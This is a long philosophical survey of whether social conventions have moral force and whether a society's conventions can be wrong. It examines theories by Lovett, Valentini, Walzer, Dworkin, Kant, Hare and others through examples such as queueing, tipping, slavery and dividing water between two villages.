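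Taylor uses this point against an example by Robert Nozick. A man's 364 neighbours set up a public address system, and each runs it for one day a year, playing records and telling stories. The man has enjoyed listening, but he never agreed to take part. Nozick thinks the man need not give up a day when his turn comes, and concludes that receiving benefits does not oblige people to contribute. Taylor replies that an imaginary scheme shows nothing about rules that belong to a real society's institutions, where the effects of each rule depend on many others.

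That may protect the duty to pay taxes from Nozick's example, but Taylor's presumption in favour of existing rules is still too generous. A society can need rules without needing every harmless rule it has. Lovett doubts, for example, that the ban on carrying more than 100 millilitres of liquid in a container onto a plane makes passengers much safer. If the ban is pointless, it seems to have no moral force, though it hardly oppresses anyone. Lovett raises the example against Melenovsky, but it is equally a problem for Taylor. She could reply that a pointless inconvenience is objectionable in itself, but she would then have to ask what good each rule does.

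### The good of being bound

In *Bound by Convention* (2022), David Owens thinks people have an interest in being under obligations to one another. *When in Rome…* (Testini 2025) explains the idea with one of Owens's examples. A father usually helps his daughter out of love, but Owens thinks she also needs him to be obliged to help her, as a matter of loyalty. Similarly, rivals in a sport value competing under rules that bind them both, independently of the exercise and the prizes. Owens thinks such obligations need social recognition, because rules that one family made up would be less rich and less stable.

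Valentini objects that an obligation does not exist merely because it would be good to have it. A lonely man does not have a brother just because it would be good for him to have one. Owens replies that a reason is something that makes sense of an action, and that the value of being bound makes sense of doing what the rules require.

Testini argues that this is not enough, because a consideration can justify an act without requiring it. Someone's need for help, for example, may make it reasonable to give up an afternoon for him without making it wrong to refuse. So Owens may have shown why it is reasonable for a visitor to a Hindu temple to take off his shoes, but not why he must. Testini adds that if only people who accept the custom are bound by it, a well-meaning tourist who forgets to take off his shoes is more to blame than one who never meant to respect the custom. Owens would deny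 that only these people are bound, since he says that people can be subject to conventions they did not choose, at least in families. But Testini finds nothing in Owens's theory that explains how, and Valentini's objection seems to stand.

### Respect for other people's commitments

Valentini wants to explain why people should follow even rules they would not have chosen, as when an atheist dresses modestly in a religious building. In *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* (2024), a summary of her book on the subject, she acknowledges that such norms can also result from injustice and perpetuate it. She therefore has to explain which ones deserve obedience.

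She begins with commitments, or firm intentions. A social norm exists when enough people in a group openly believe that everyone ought to follow a rule and are committed to its being followed. Respecting people as agents includes respecting their commitments, so everyone has a pro tanto duty to comply with the norm. The duty holds only if the commitments are authentic and morally permissible, and if respecting them is not too burdensome. Someone committed to keeping castes apart has no claim to anyone's cooperation, because the commitment is impermissible. But jumping a queue in London disrespects people who are committed to queueing.

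Lovett replies with the counterexample of a Parisian who firmly intends that Londoners stop queueing and play rock-paper-scissors to decide who gets on the bus. His intention seems permissible, since chance is a fair way to allocate seats. Yet Londoners have no duty to start playing, and they would have none even if everyone in France shared his intention.

Valentini might say that changing the system would burden Londoners too much, but Lovett points out that some of them don't care how they board. She might also say that Londoners have a duty so slight that almost anything outweighs it. But then the duty to follow social norms would be slight too, yet an English aunt who constantly comments on her nephew's love life does something seriously wrong.

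A better reply would be that commitments count only when they come from people whom the matter concerns. London's bus queues concern Londoners, who use the buses, but not the Parisian. Lovett thinks that social norms determine whose business something is, and that democratic norms make London's queues a matter for Londoners. A non-conventionalist could instead appeal to a general principle that people should decide matters that mainly affect them. On either view, the duty depends on a norm or principle as well as on the commitments.

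Nieswandt makes a similar objection. She imagines a neighbour who parades down the street every morning wearing only a flag, and would like passers-by to stand to attention. She thinks they have no duty to do so, even though his wish is sincere and standing still would be easy for them. She asks why, if they would have a duty to stand for a national anthem, it should matter that a convention requires them to stand for the anthem while only a private conviction lies behind the neighbour's wish. This is hard to answer on Valentini's theory, because it bases both duties on respect for commitments.

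Lovett also doubts that people's commitments to norms usually deserve so much respect, because people pick up most norms without thinking. He cites an experiment by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which three-year-olds watched an adult push a block into a gutter with a wooden bat. When a puppet got the block there by tilting the table, the children told it off. This suggests that people start enforcing norms before they can reflect on them, but an adult may later think about a norm and decide to keep it.

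### Doing one's fair share

Lovett's own theory starts from duties that people have together. If a stranger is trapped under a log that takes five people to lift, no one person can have a duty to lift it, but five people standing nearby have a collective duty to do so. Lovett thinks societies have many collective duties, such as ensuring that people share goods fairly and earn enough from their work.

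Collective duties are hard to carry out by persuasion alone. People favour themselves and their friends, and they often don't know what others are doing or have already received. Social norms help with both problems, because people readily adopt the norms around them and so behave more predictably. If a norm is the most reliable way of carrying out a collective duty, people have a collective duty to maintain it. Each person must then do a fair share, which means making the kind of sacrifice that would achieve the goal if everyone made it. For most norms, this means internalising the norm, or treating it as a standard for oneself and others.

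In London, queueing spreads waiting time fairly, since people at the back will on average wait about as long as people at the front already have. A Londoner who joins the queue does his share to maintain this norm. Rome has no such norm, though perhaps Romans ought to start one. In New York, tipping ensures that waiters earn enough, and a diner must tip even if, like Lovett, he has never been a waiter and gains little from the norm. This gives Lovett's theory an advantage over Rawls's, which covers only people who have accepted a practice's benefits. Lovett thinks English and Chinese family norms strike different but equally good balances between close family ties and people's control over their own lives.

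A norm does not have to be the best possible one to create duties. Lovett asks whether its likely replacement would serve the norm's goal less well. New Yorkers might do better to pay waiters higher wages, but they must go on tipping if the likely alternative is that waiters earn less. Lovett thinks Nozick's neighbours have no claim on the man's time because relieving boredom is not a serious enough goal to create a collective duty.

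Owens objects that this theory also identifies the wrong victim. A queue-jumper fails everyone who shares the collective duty, but he especially wrongs the people in the queue. Lovett answers that people owe it to others not to foreseeably harm them by acting wrongly. A drunk driver wrongs everyone he endangers, and he more seriously wrongs anyone he hits. In the same way, the queue-jumper wrongs the people he keeps waiting.

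The answer works well for queues but less well for promises. Suppose Romeo has forgotten the arrangement and gone out, so Juliet's absence doesn't inconvenience him. In a similar case, someone borrows a camper's barbecue without permission and returns it before the camper notices. Lovett replies that the borrower harms the camper's interest in controlling what happens to the barbecue. But Romeo seems to have an interest in controlling where Juliet is at five only because she promised him, so it would be circular to use that interest to explain her duty to keep the promise.

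Another difficulty is that a violation nobody discovers does not weaken the norm. A man might, for example, hide some cash payments from the tax authorities. Lovett replies that the man's duty is to internalise the norm of paying taxes, and that someone who had really done so would not cheat in secret. The knave might ask why he should internalise the norm without an exception for undetectable cheating. Lovett's definition of a fair share gives a better answer, because if everyone hid their cash payments, the taxes would not come in, whether or not anyone knew why.

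A harder case for Lovett is a man who spends a fortune on advertisements for tipping but never tips. He does more to maintain the norm than ordinary diners do, yet he still seems to act wrongly. Lovett explains this by saying the man puts himself above the people he expects to tip. Lovett admits that this explanation goes beyond the fair share theory, but thinks such people are rare.

### Whether norms have force of their own

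Some philosophers doubt that social norms have any special moral force. On what Testini calls the deflationary view, a social norm only changes the circumstances in which people apply moral principles that do not depend on the norm. The duty to keep to the right where others do is then just a case of the duty not to endanger people.

Lovett gives two arguments against this view. A duty to keep waiters out of poverty cannot explain why he must tip at expensive restaurants, where the waiters earn much more than he does. And if all these duties came from principles that hold everywhere, it would be puzzling that Londoners must queue and Romans need not.

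The puzzle is smaller than Lovett suggests, because one principle can require different acts in different places, as traffic rules show. A deflationist could say that Londoners who arrive early wait patiently because they expect to board first, and that pushing in takes advantage of them, whereas Romans have no such expectation. Likewise, even a well-paid waiter in New York serves a table on the understanding that the diners will tip, and diners who know this but don't tip take advantage of him.

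Lovett is also closer to the deflationists than he seems. The duty to do one's fair share is not a convention, and neither are the collective duties to distribute goods fairly and pay people enough. Nieswandt would have to class Lovett's theory with Rawls's, since both derive the duty to comply with good norms from a general principle. Lovett and the deflationists disagree about whether people have a duty to maintain a norm because it serves a moral goal, or only a duty not to harm or exploit the people who rely on it. They could disagree about a diner whose waiter expects no tip from him, perhaps because the waiter thinks the diner is a foreigner who does not know the custom.

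Adams (2024), in *Moralism and Realism in Theorizing Social Norms*, questions the search for one principle that explains every binding norm, from queueing to the law. He thinks people can consider most norms individually. Fairness might explain why Londoners should queue, and respect for worshippers might explain why a man should take off his hat in church. Some other norms might have no moral force.

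## Whether a society's conventions can be wrong

Nieswandt, Lovett and Valentini can each deny that the landowner's neighbours have given him a right to keep slaves, because they test conventions by standards that are not conventions. A philosopher who thinks all moral standards rest on convention cannot use such tests and needs another way to explain how a society's conventions could be wrong.

### The argument from criticism

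Critics of conventionalism often argue as follows:

1. If all moral standards bind people because they are their society's conventions, then a society's basic conventions cannot be morally wrong.
2. Some societies have had basic conventions that were morally wrong, such as the conventions that permitted slavery.
3. Therefore, it is false that all moral standards bind people because they are their society's conventions.

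A convention is basic if its authority does not come from any other convention of the same society. People can criticise an office dress code, which is not basic, by appealing to their society's rules about fair treatment. But a thorough conventionalist can judge a basic convention only by the conventions of another society, which have no authority in this one.

The second premise is a moral judgment, and a conventionalist may object that it assumes what the critics are trying to prove. But most people make this judgment before they have any view about what grounds morality, and they are surer of it than of any theory. If the two conflict, it is reasonable for them to give up the theory. The argument will not persuade someone who would rather give up the judgment.

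Benedict seems to have accepted a consequence of this kind. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo quote her claim that "it is morally good" and "it is habitual" have historically been synonymous. If she were right, a visitor to the landowner's country could find out whether slavery was good there just by watching what people usually did.

*Pojman's Arguments Against Conventionalism* (Lee, 2004) briefly lists several related objections from Louis Pojman, an American philosopher who wrote ethics textbooks. Pojman argued that if relativism is right, nobody can criticise people outside their own culture, and moral reformers are always wrong. He also thought that conventionalist relativism seems to reduce to subjectivism.

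### Reformers, progress and overlapping groups

Suppose a woman in the landowner's country begins to campaign against slavery when nearly everyone there accepts it. If her society's conventions determine what is wrong, her claim that slavery is wrong is false. Over thirty years she persuades her neighbours, and they adopt a rule against it. On this view, her claim has become true, but only because she persuaded people to believe it while it was false.

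A conventionalist can reply that the abolitionist was proposing new rules, not describing the existing ones. Before Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, a Swede could argue for the change without accusing other drivers of doing anything wrong. The comparison does not fit the abolitionist very well, because she gives the wrongness of slavery as her reason for changing the rule, and she may also think that the owners owe something to the people they have already enslaved.

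Moral progress raises a similar problem. A conventionalist can recognise some improvements, such as Hume's two farmers starting to help each other, which leaves both better off by their own standards. A society can also get better at keeping the rules it already has. The abolition of slavery need not be an improvement of either kind, because the owners lose by it and the society may have been keeping its old rules perfectly. The change was an improvement by the new rules but a decline by the old ones, and someone who thinks that each set of rules had full authority in its own time cannot say that only the first description is correct.

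It may also be unclear whose conventions count. Suppose the landowner belongs to a small church that forbids slavery, though his country permits it. A conventionalist could say that he acts wrongly as a church member but not as a citizen, but the landowner still has to decide whether to free his slaves. If the larger group's rules take priority, the church can never be right when it disagrees with the nation. If the rules he accepts take priority, he can escape the church's rule by leaving. That would support Pojman's suspicion, since the landowner's own attitude would decide what was right for him.

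### Judging others by one's own principles

Harman thinks a conventionalist can criticise both other societies and their own. People can judge another society by the principles they themselves hold, and they can use some of those principles to criticise other principles they hold.

Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, gives some support to the first part of this reply in *Interlude*, a short discussion of relativism. He thinks relativists are confused when they try to derive a rule for how all societies should treat one another from the fact that societies have different values. If societies disagree about ultimate moral questions, they can also disagree about whether to tolerate each other's practices. Pojman was therefore too quick to say that relativism makes criticism of other cultures impossible. A society that has abolished slavery may well have a convention of condemning it everywhere.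 Williams adds that it is hard to see a morality as applying to only one group, partly because people tend to mean their moral judgments to apply more widely.

The landowner's society can condemn the abolitionists in the same way, by its own principles, and on Harman's view neither side need be mistaken. The abolitionists' condemnation also gives the landowner no reason to change, and Harman could call slavery terrible, as he did the gangster's murders, without thinking that the landowner has any reason to stop. Critics can therefore restate their argument. If all moral standards are conventions, people who live under consistent conventions never have a moral reason to reject them. Harman can accept this and deny that the landowner must have had such a reason. Many people will find it harder to deny that the landowner had one than to deny that slavery is wrong by the standards of later societies.

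On the second part of Harman's reply, the reformer can say something true from the start. If her society forbids people to take advantage of the weak but permits slavery, she can use that rule to argue against slavery. But an inconsistency shows only that something has to change. Slave owners in the United States could have become consistent by giving up the principle that all men are created equal, and John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, did reject that principle in an 1848 speech. A critic who says he gave up the wrong convention needs some reason to prefer equality to slavery, and the fact that both are conventions does not provide one.

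### Walzer and Dworkin on shared meanings

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, says much more than Harman about how critics can work from within a society. As Scanlon explains in *Local Justice*, Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) argues that a society's distribution of goods is just or unjust only by the standard of the goods' social meanings, the ways its members understand and value them. These meanings differ between societies. The ancient Greeks gave the public free drama but did very little for the poor, while medieval communities provided for people's souls and neglected their bodies.

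Walzer thinks Americans understand medical care as something to distribute by need, punishment by desert and university places by talent. Each good belongs to its own sphere, and people act unjustly when they use success in one sphere to take control of another. George Pullman, who manufactured railway carriages, built a town around his factory and tried to own his workers' lives as he owned his machines. In Walzer's view, Pullman acted unjustly by using his success in the market to dominate politics and citizenship.

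Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, reviewed Walzer's book in The New York Review of Books in April 1983. He objected that Americans do not share the meanings that Walzer's argument requires. They pay taxes for medical research and for some treatment of the old and the poor, but they let other people buy much better treatment. They disagree about whether elective surgery should be free and whether anyone "needs" a heart transplant. Dworkin concluded that medicine has no shared social meaning in the United States. If justice depended on shared meanings, he argued, no policy on medicine could be just, and politics would be a selfish struggle.

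Walzer wrote that a society whose members disagree should be faithful to their disagreements, for instance by allowing "alternative distributions". Dworkin finds this mysterious, because a country that has to decide whether political action committees may pay for election campaigns cannot be faithful to both sides.

Dworkin also argues that Walzer's theory conflicts with the convention that matters most. Americans are used to asking whether a settled arrangement is fair, and they expect, as Dworkin puts it, that "justice is our critic not our mirror". Koons (2003), in *Consensus and Excellence of Reasons*, looks for an account that respects this expectation. He thinks it plausible that moral judgments get their authority from people's actual practice of evaluating things, but unlikely that a judgment is correct just because the practice endorses it. Dworkin's point is a good one against Walzer,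 who wants theories to respect a society's traditions, but it has less force where people have no tradition of questioning their institutions.

Walzer answered in The New York Review of Books that July by distinguishing disagreement within a tradition from disagreement between people of radically different traditions. Americans who argue about racial quotas mostly agree that jobs have something to do with talent and performance, but they interpret this shared meaning differently and disagree about how strict the connection should be. Where traditions are radically different, he thinks people may have to negotiate a political settlement in place of justice.

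Walzer compares the social critic to Hercules, Dworkin's own ideal judge, who decides hard cases by working out the principles already present in his community's laws and institutions. Walzer thinks social critics usually do something similar. They complain that the wealthy are buying offices, that punishment falls on the poor instead of the guilty, or that the Party keeps the best goods for its members. He likewise argues that Americans ought to provide medical care more equally, because of how they value it and because they already provide it to some people from common funds. He doubts that Dworkin could end such arguments by appealing to a general formula outside the tradition, since people would go on disputing the formula.

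In a reply printed with the letter, Dworkin asks what makes one interpretation of a tradition better than another. The American record on medicine fits at least three. Medicine may belong to the market, with free care for the poor as an inconsistent exception; it may belong to need, with the advantages of the rich as the exception; or justice may require exactly the mixture that Americans have. Hercules would choose between interpretations that fit the record about equally well by asking which comes closest to what abstract justice requires. If Walzer did the same, he would be relying on a standard of justice independent of convention. He could not avoid this by saying that abstract justice is only what the conventions require, because that would be circular.

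Dworkin adds that people do not each belong to exactly one tradition. American liberals and members of the Moral Majority, a conservative Christian movement, both believe the state must treat everyone justly, but they disagree about whether it should regulate private morals. Deciding which side better understands the idea they share means taking sides, and nobody could do it just by studying American customs.

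Walzer is right that people can disagree about a meaning they share, as two judges can disagree about a statute they both accept. He also thinks that some accounts of a society are deep and inclusive while others are shallow and partisan, and an account can be more inclusive without being closer to abstract justice. This standard would rule out interpretations that ignore most of what a society does, but it would not let us choose between Dworkin's three accounts of American medicine. Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, similarly complains that Walzer pays too little attention to social diversity and offers no clear method for resolving conflicts.

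Walzer finds it odd to suppose that principles of justice suitable for Americans must also suit ancient Babylonians. Dworkin agrees that justice might require different things in the two societies, but he thinks that more general principles determine which differences matter. Someone who shares Dworkin's view could accept most of Walzer's examples without being a conventionalist.

### A consistent and oppressive society

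Most real societies have broken some promise or neglected some principle that critics can appeal to, but we can imagine one that has not. It has an upper caste that owns the land and fills every office, and a lower caste that does the work. Officials whip anyone in the lower caste who disobeys. Nobody believes in equality, and everyone, including the lower caste, thinks that birth determines what people deserve. The upper caste scrupulously keeps the rules that apply to it.

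On Harman's view, outsiders can condemn this society, but its members make no moral mistake. A labourer who starts to resent her position might persuade others to stop working until they get better terms. Harman would see this as the kind of bargaining that changes moralities, and reform may happen that way. But if the strike fails, nobody has broken any principle her society accepts, and her complaint seems to have been only a demand that she was too weak to enforce.

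A critic following Walzer's approach would look for a good that the society distributes against its social meaning and would find none. According to Dworkin's review, Walzer holds that a caste system is just in a society whose traditions accept it. Walzer called this a very partial account of his views and left the subject for another occasion. When he discusses societies with several traditions, however, he says that people may deny that a distribution is just if one group imposed it instead of negotiating. He might say the same about a system that depends on whipping. He could also call the whipping cruel without calling it unjust, since, as Scanlon notes, he does not rule out moral principles that apply to societies that do not accept them. Either reply would let Walzer condemn the upper caste, but by a standard that this society has not adopted.

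A conventionalist may doubt that any society has been so consistent, because oppressed people usually have objections that their rulers suppress. That is probably true, but the difficulty remains. If the wrongness of whipping depended on those objections, the rulers could make whipping permissible by successfully training children not to object.

### Whether the wrongness of torture is an accident

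Conventions could have been different, so if torture is wrong by convention, it seems that a different convention would have made it permissible. Yet many people believe that torture would be wrong whatever anyone had agreed, though experiments are a better guide than philosophers to how common this belief is. The ban on torture, like the ban on murder, seems to have no equally good alternative.

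Verbeek considers this the most fundamental objection to conventionalism in moral philosophy. He points out that not every pattern of behaviour could last as a convention. For example, nobody would go on helping a neighbour who always cheated him. This excludes less than it might seem to, because a rule that always favours one group can still be stable.

Verbeek also suggests that an option can stand out for moral reasons, not just because people have chosen it before. If everyone refrains from murder, for instance, nobody suffers harm. This could draw people towards a convention against murder, and their having one would then be no accident. The moral reasons cannot include the rule against murder itself, because the convention would then not help explain the rule.

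Verbeek calls this reply a Trojan horse. If the moral reasons count in favour of refraining from murder, people already have a reason to refrain, and there is no coordination problem for a convention to solve. If the moral reasons do not count in favour of refraining, it is an accident that people came to expect restraint from one another, and they might have developed a different convention.

The strength of the moral reasons matters here. Suppose that two armies are at war and each must decide whether to torture its prisoners. Each wants its policy to match the enemy's, which is worth 1 to it, while a mismatch is worth 0. Now add a moral reason to spare prisoners, worth *m* to an army that spares them. The payoffs to each army are:

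| | Enemy spares prisoners | Enemy tortures prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| **Army spares prisoners** | 1 + *m* | *m* |
| **Army tortures prisoners** | 0 | 1 |

If *m* is greater than 1, each army does better by sparing its prisoners whatever the enemy does, and no convention is necessary. If *m* is less than 1, both armies do best when both spare their prisoners, but both torturing them is also an equilibrium. Verbeek's dilemma is therefore slightly too strict, since a weak moral reason would leave a coordination problem for a convention to solve. This does not help the conventionalist much, because a convention of torture would still be possible, and an army living under it would have more reason to torture than to refrain.

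Verbeek's own solution is to separate the question of whether a convention is justified from the question of whether a person is justified in following a convention that already exists. He accepts that Lewis's kind of theory cannot really answer the first, beyond describing what caused the convention. He thinks it answers the second well, because each person has sufficient reason to comply when others comply and expect it. But a member of a group that always loses under a convention may have the same sort of reason to give way, and a reformer wants to know whether her society should have the convention at all.

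### Deep conventions and human need

In *The Morality of Pluralism*, John Kekes treats some conventions as much less open to variation than others. According to *Pluralism Without Relativism*, a review of the book in First Things, he begins with primary values, the basic physical, psychological and political needs that come from human nature. Secondary values are the different forms that societies give to these. Everyone needs food, for example, but people can disagree about what makes a good dinner. Deep conventions, which include prohibitions of murder, torture and slavery, set limits within which people can make good lives for themselves. Kekes allows exceptions even to these, because he thinks no single value always overrides the rest.

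Kekes applies the idea to the Dinka of southern Sudan, who used to bury their spear-masters alive until the Sudanese government banned the custom. The spear-masters died willingly, believing that their last breath gave new life to the tribe. Kekes does not think the Dinka were guilty of intentional murder. But he holds that the custom violated the deep convention protecting human life, because a dying man's breath does not benefit the people at his graveside. He compares this with the possibility that doctors will one day find blood transfusions to be harmful.

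This example makes it doubtful that deep conventions bind people because they are conventions. Kekes judges the burials by their effect on human life, whatever the Dinka believed about them. The landowner's society raises a similar difficulty. If deep conventions are rules that a society has, his society may have no deep convention against slavery. If they are rules that it ought to have because people need them, Kekes can condemn slavery there, but then the need, rather than any convention, explains why slavery is wrong. Kekes also wants to protect deep conventions within "morally acceptable traditions", which requires a way to tell which traditions are acceptable.

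The reviewer thinks Kekes's appeals to human nature lead back towards monism, the belief in one common moral standard, which Kekes wanted to avoid. That does not follow if people have several basic needs that can conflict. A non-conventionalist could agree with Kekes that no single good outranks all the others.

A useful test is whether one person can serve the need behind a rule by following it when nobody else does. A customer who stands in line at a crowded bar where nobody else queues helps no one, but a guard who refuses to torture in a prison where all the other guards do it spares his prisoner great pain. The prisoner's need gives the guard a reason to refuse whatever the others do, so his duty not to torture does not depend on their adopting the rule. A society may still need a convention against torture, because many guards would not refuse on their own and prisoners need to know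 that they are safe. Property and promising differ from torture because several different rules could meet the need, and someone who follows one of them alone may achieve very little.

A passage on natural rights in Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* accepts that basic needs come from human nature and that it is normally bad to stop people from satisfying them, but it treats an entitlement to non-interference as making sense only in a society with laws and conventions. On this view, torturing the prisoner where no rule forbids it would be bad but would not violate his rights. The guard could still have a duty not to torture him, provided that another person's pain can give the guard a reason whatever his own aims are.

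## Standards that do not rest on convention

A guard who refuses to torture a prisoner has a reason to refuse whatever the other guards do. Other cases are harder because several people need the same thing and cannot all have as much as they want. Philosophers have proposed several standards for such cases that do not rely on custom. The best known are the greatest benefit, rules that everyone could follow, principles that nobody could reasonably reject, what human beings need to live well, and a minimum of fair procedure. A case where no custom exists is a good test of whether these standards are practical.

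### Two villages and 120 litres of water

Two villages, one of 10 people and one of 20, have 120 litres of water between them. They have never dealt with each other and have no rule about water. Each person needs 3 litres to survive the day, so keeping everyone alive takes 90 litres. The other 30 could go equally to each person, equally to each village, or to the village that dug the well. The table shows how many litres each person would have, including the 3 for survival.

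| How the villages divide the 30 litres | Small village | Large village |
|---|---|---|
| Equally per person | 4 | 4 |
| Equally per village | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| All to the small village, which dug the well | 6 | 3 |
| All to the large village, which dug the well | 3 | 4.5 |

If each village took half of the whole 120 litres, the result would be the same as in the third row. Everyone would survive, but only by luck. If the large village had 25 people, they would get 2.4 litres each and die, although there would still be enough water to save everyone.

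A standard can fail in two ways to pick out one division. It may be silent, in that it does not apply to the question, as the rules of chess do not apply to tipping. Or it may apply but permit several divisions. If it permits all of them, none is wrong by that standard, whereas if it is silent, we still have to find out whether another standard rules some of them out.

### The greatest benefit

John Stuart Mill, a nineteenth-century English philosopher, held that actions are right to the extent that they tend to promote happiness, and that everyone's happiness counts equally. The Mohists had a similar standard, though they gave Heaven a part in it. In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) divide utilitarianism into three claims: people should choose actions by their consequences, judge consequences by how well off individuals are, and add up the individuals' welfare to get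 a total.

Mill argued that happiness is desirable because people desire it for its own sake. Thirst is bad for a thirsty man whatever his neighbours think. Utilitarians therefore treat customs as open to assessment. Stuart Hampshire, an English philosopher, wrote in The New York Review of Books that they apply the same test to conventions, manners and laws as to individual actions. He credited them with a record of successful social criticism, but thought their theory had since become an obstruction.

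The Australian philosopher Peter Singer defended a related principle in a 1972 article on famine, that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Anyone who accepts that a passer-by must pull a drowning child out of a pond, even if it ruins his clothes, seems to accept something like this principle. Singer thought it made no difference that most people did not consider it wrong to give little to famine relief.

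The standard of greatest benefit determines how to share the 90 litres if a life is worth more than anything else the water could do. Suppose the villagers let one man die and shared his 3 litres among the other 29. Each would get about a tenth of a litre more, which hardly makes up for a death. But a utilitarian has to compare totals, so if enough small comforts could add up to more than a life, letting him die would be right. Singer's principle supports saving him more directly, because nobody who goes without a tenth of a litre gives up anything comparable to a life.

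How to divide the other 30 litres depends on how much extra water benefits people. A person's first extra litre is probably worth more to him than his second. Suppose the benefit to each person is the square root of the number of extra litres he gets. Equal shares per person then give a total benefit of 30. Equal shares per village give about 29.6, because the small village gains less than the large village loses. Giving everything to the diggers gives about 17.3 if they are the small village and 24.5 if they are the large one. On these assumptions, each person should get an equal share of the extra water.

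Different facts would give a different answer. If each village has an ox that will die without 15 litres, equal shares per village may be best, because they save both animals. If people will dig more wells when they can keep the extra water, rewarding the diggers may be best. If every extra litre is worth the same to whoever drinks it, all the divisions produce the same total, and the standard permits any of them. In each case the standard applies, but people may not know enough to use it.

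Sen and Williams object that utilitarians take a narrow view of a person. They compare people, on this view, to petrol tanks in a study of a country's fuel consumption, where only the total matters. A utilitarian cares who dug a well only if rewarding the diggers has good effects. Sen and Williams also point out that people under an oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, so a theory that measures welfare by desires may give freedom too little weight. If a lower caste has learned to want little, such a theory could understate what is wrong with how the caste is treated. A utilitarian can measure suffering instead, but still has to explain why freedom would matter to someone who did not suffer from lacking it.

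### Kant's test

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that a moral requirement must bind everyone in the same way. Hampshire (1982) explains in *Against Simplicity* that Kant therefore concluded that moral requirements must come from the reason people share and not from their circumstances, which rules out custom as a source.

In his best-known test, from the *Groundwork* (1785), Kant says that a person should act only on a maxim, or principle of action, that he can at the same time will to be a universal law. Some maxims fail because they could not work as universal laws. If everyone who needed money made false promises to repay it, nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could borrow money by making one. Others could be universal laws, but nobody can consistently will them. Kant thought that people could exist in a world where nobody helped anyone else. But everyone has aims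 and may at some time need help to achieve them, so nobody can rationally want to live in such a world.

This second part of the test settles the case of the 90 litres. Suppose a villager has 6 litres and wants to keep them all while his neighbour dies of thirst. To make his maxim universal, he would have to accept that others could let him die if he were in his neighbour's position, which would end all his aims. Kant gave people much freedom to decide when and how much to help, but it is hard to see how that freedom could extend to letting someone die for a more comfortable day when only these villagers have water.

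The test does not settle how to divide the other 30 litres. Everyone could divide water by person, divide it by village, or leave it to whoever dug the well, and none of these rules undermines itself. The test therefore permits each of them, but the villages cannot follow them all at once. In his later *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argues that people who cannot avoid living side by side must put themselves under a common law that settles what belongs to whom. This argument would require the villages to adopt a rule, but it does not determine which one.

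### Hegel's charge that the test is empty

In Sen and Williams's collection, Hampshire cites G. W. F. Hegel, a German philosopher of the generation after Kant, who criticised Kant's moral law as too abstract. Hegel argued that Kant's moral test has no content of its own and can condemn an act only if people already take some institution for granted.

Kant gave the example of a man who is holding a deposit whose owner has died without leaving any record of it, and who wonders whether to keep it. Kant argued that if everyone kept deposits whenever nobody could prove they existed, there would be no more deposits. Hegel replied that a world without deposits is not contradictory. In his *Philosophy of Right* (1821), he said the same of a world without property and even of a world without human beings. On this view, a thief contradicts himself only if he has already accepted that there should be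 property.

This seems right about the 30 litres. Suppose the small village dug the well, and people from the large village come at night and take the extra water. A Kantian might object that if everyone took other people's property, there would be no property, but this assumes that the diggers own the water, which the villages have not decided. One could follow John Locke and say that the diggers own it because they worked for it, but that would be a further principle that Kant's test does not supply.

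Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher, has given the best-known reply on Kant's behalf. She argues that the man's maxim, as a universal law, contradicts his own purpose. He wants to keep the deposit as his own and spend it, so he relies on other people to respect property. If everyone acted as he does, he could not achieve his purpose. It therefore does not matter that a world without property is possible, because his purpose depends on property.

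This answer works well against people who exploit an institution, including Hume's sensible knave, but less well against someone who does not care about the institution. A thirsty man who drinks from the well at night does not need anyone to respect his ownership of the water once he has drunk it. Korsgaard recognises that killing is also a difficult case for her because, unlike promising, it does not depend on a practice. If everyone killed their enemies, killing would still be possible. A Kantian can say that a killer usually wants to live to enjoy what he gains, but this does not apply to a man who wants revenge and does not mind dying for it.

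Kantians also have replies that do not involve institutions. Their argument for helping others relies on human vulnerability, which would exist even without property or promises. Kant also had a second formula, that people must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. This formula explains more clearly why the man who wants revenge acts wrongly. The landowner who keeps slaves also acts wrongly by this formula, whatever his society thinks. But a critic may ask for a separate argument for it, since it appears to contain much more than the first formula.

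Kant argued for property rather than assuming it, on the grounds that it would be irrational to forbid people ever to own things they could use. If he was right, there must be some system of property, but it could be any of several. Hegel's charge therefore fails for the 90 litres and largely succeeds for the 30. Hegel did not conclude that morality is arbitrary, because he thought that people find their particular duties in the family, economic life and the state, and that these institutions can themselves be rational.

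### Hare and everyone's point of view

R. M. Hare, an English philosopher, also started from universal rules but reached a form of utilitarianism. He argues in Sen and Williams's collection that anyone who makes a moral judgment prescribes the same thing for every situation of the same kind, whichever position he would occupy in it. Hare takes this to be part of the logic of moral words, so it does not depend on which acts a society approves of. Someone who judges this way must give equal weight to the equal interests of everyone involved and so, Hare thinks, will try to satisfy those interests as far as possible.

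A villager who followed Hare would imagine being each of the 30 people in turn, with that person's desires instead of his own. He would not sacrifice one life for 29 slightly larger drinks, since he would not want that if he had to be the person who died as well as each of the 29 who drank. He would probably share the remaining water equally per person. Hare's two utilitarian reasons for being fairly egalitarian are that people usually get less out of each additional unit of a good and that inequality tends to produce envy and hatred.

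Hare's method avoids Hegel's charge, because people's desires give it content. But it gives weight to desires that most people would rather ignore. Hare discusses a Nazi whose desire to be rid of Jews is so strong that it outweighs all the suffering this would cause, and he accepts that his theory would then require people to satisfy it. He replies that such a person is unlikely ever to exist, and that ordinary moral feelings did not develop to deal with fantastic cases. That may be so, but many people will think that the Nazi's desire should not count in favour of murder at all.

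Hare is more helpful on the practical side. He distinguishes careful moral thinking, which takes time and full information, from the principles people rely on in everyday life, often under stress. A thirsty villager cannot calculate everyone's interests, and if he tries, he will probably favour himself. Parents should therefore teach their children general principles that they will be very reluctant to break. The villages might teach that nobody may drink more than 3 litres until everyone has had 3. Such a rule could become a custom, but that would not be the reason for having it.

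### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Scanlon, whose account of promising also does without a social practice, proposes a different test in the same collection as Hare. An act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". The people judging the rules want principles that others with the same aim could also accept. The agreement is hypothetical, so the test does not depend on which rules a society has adopted.

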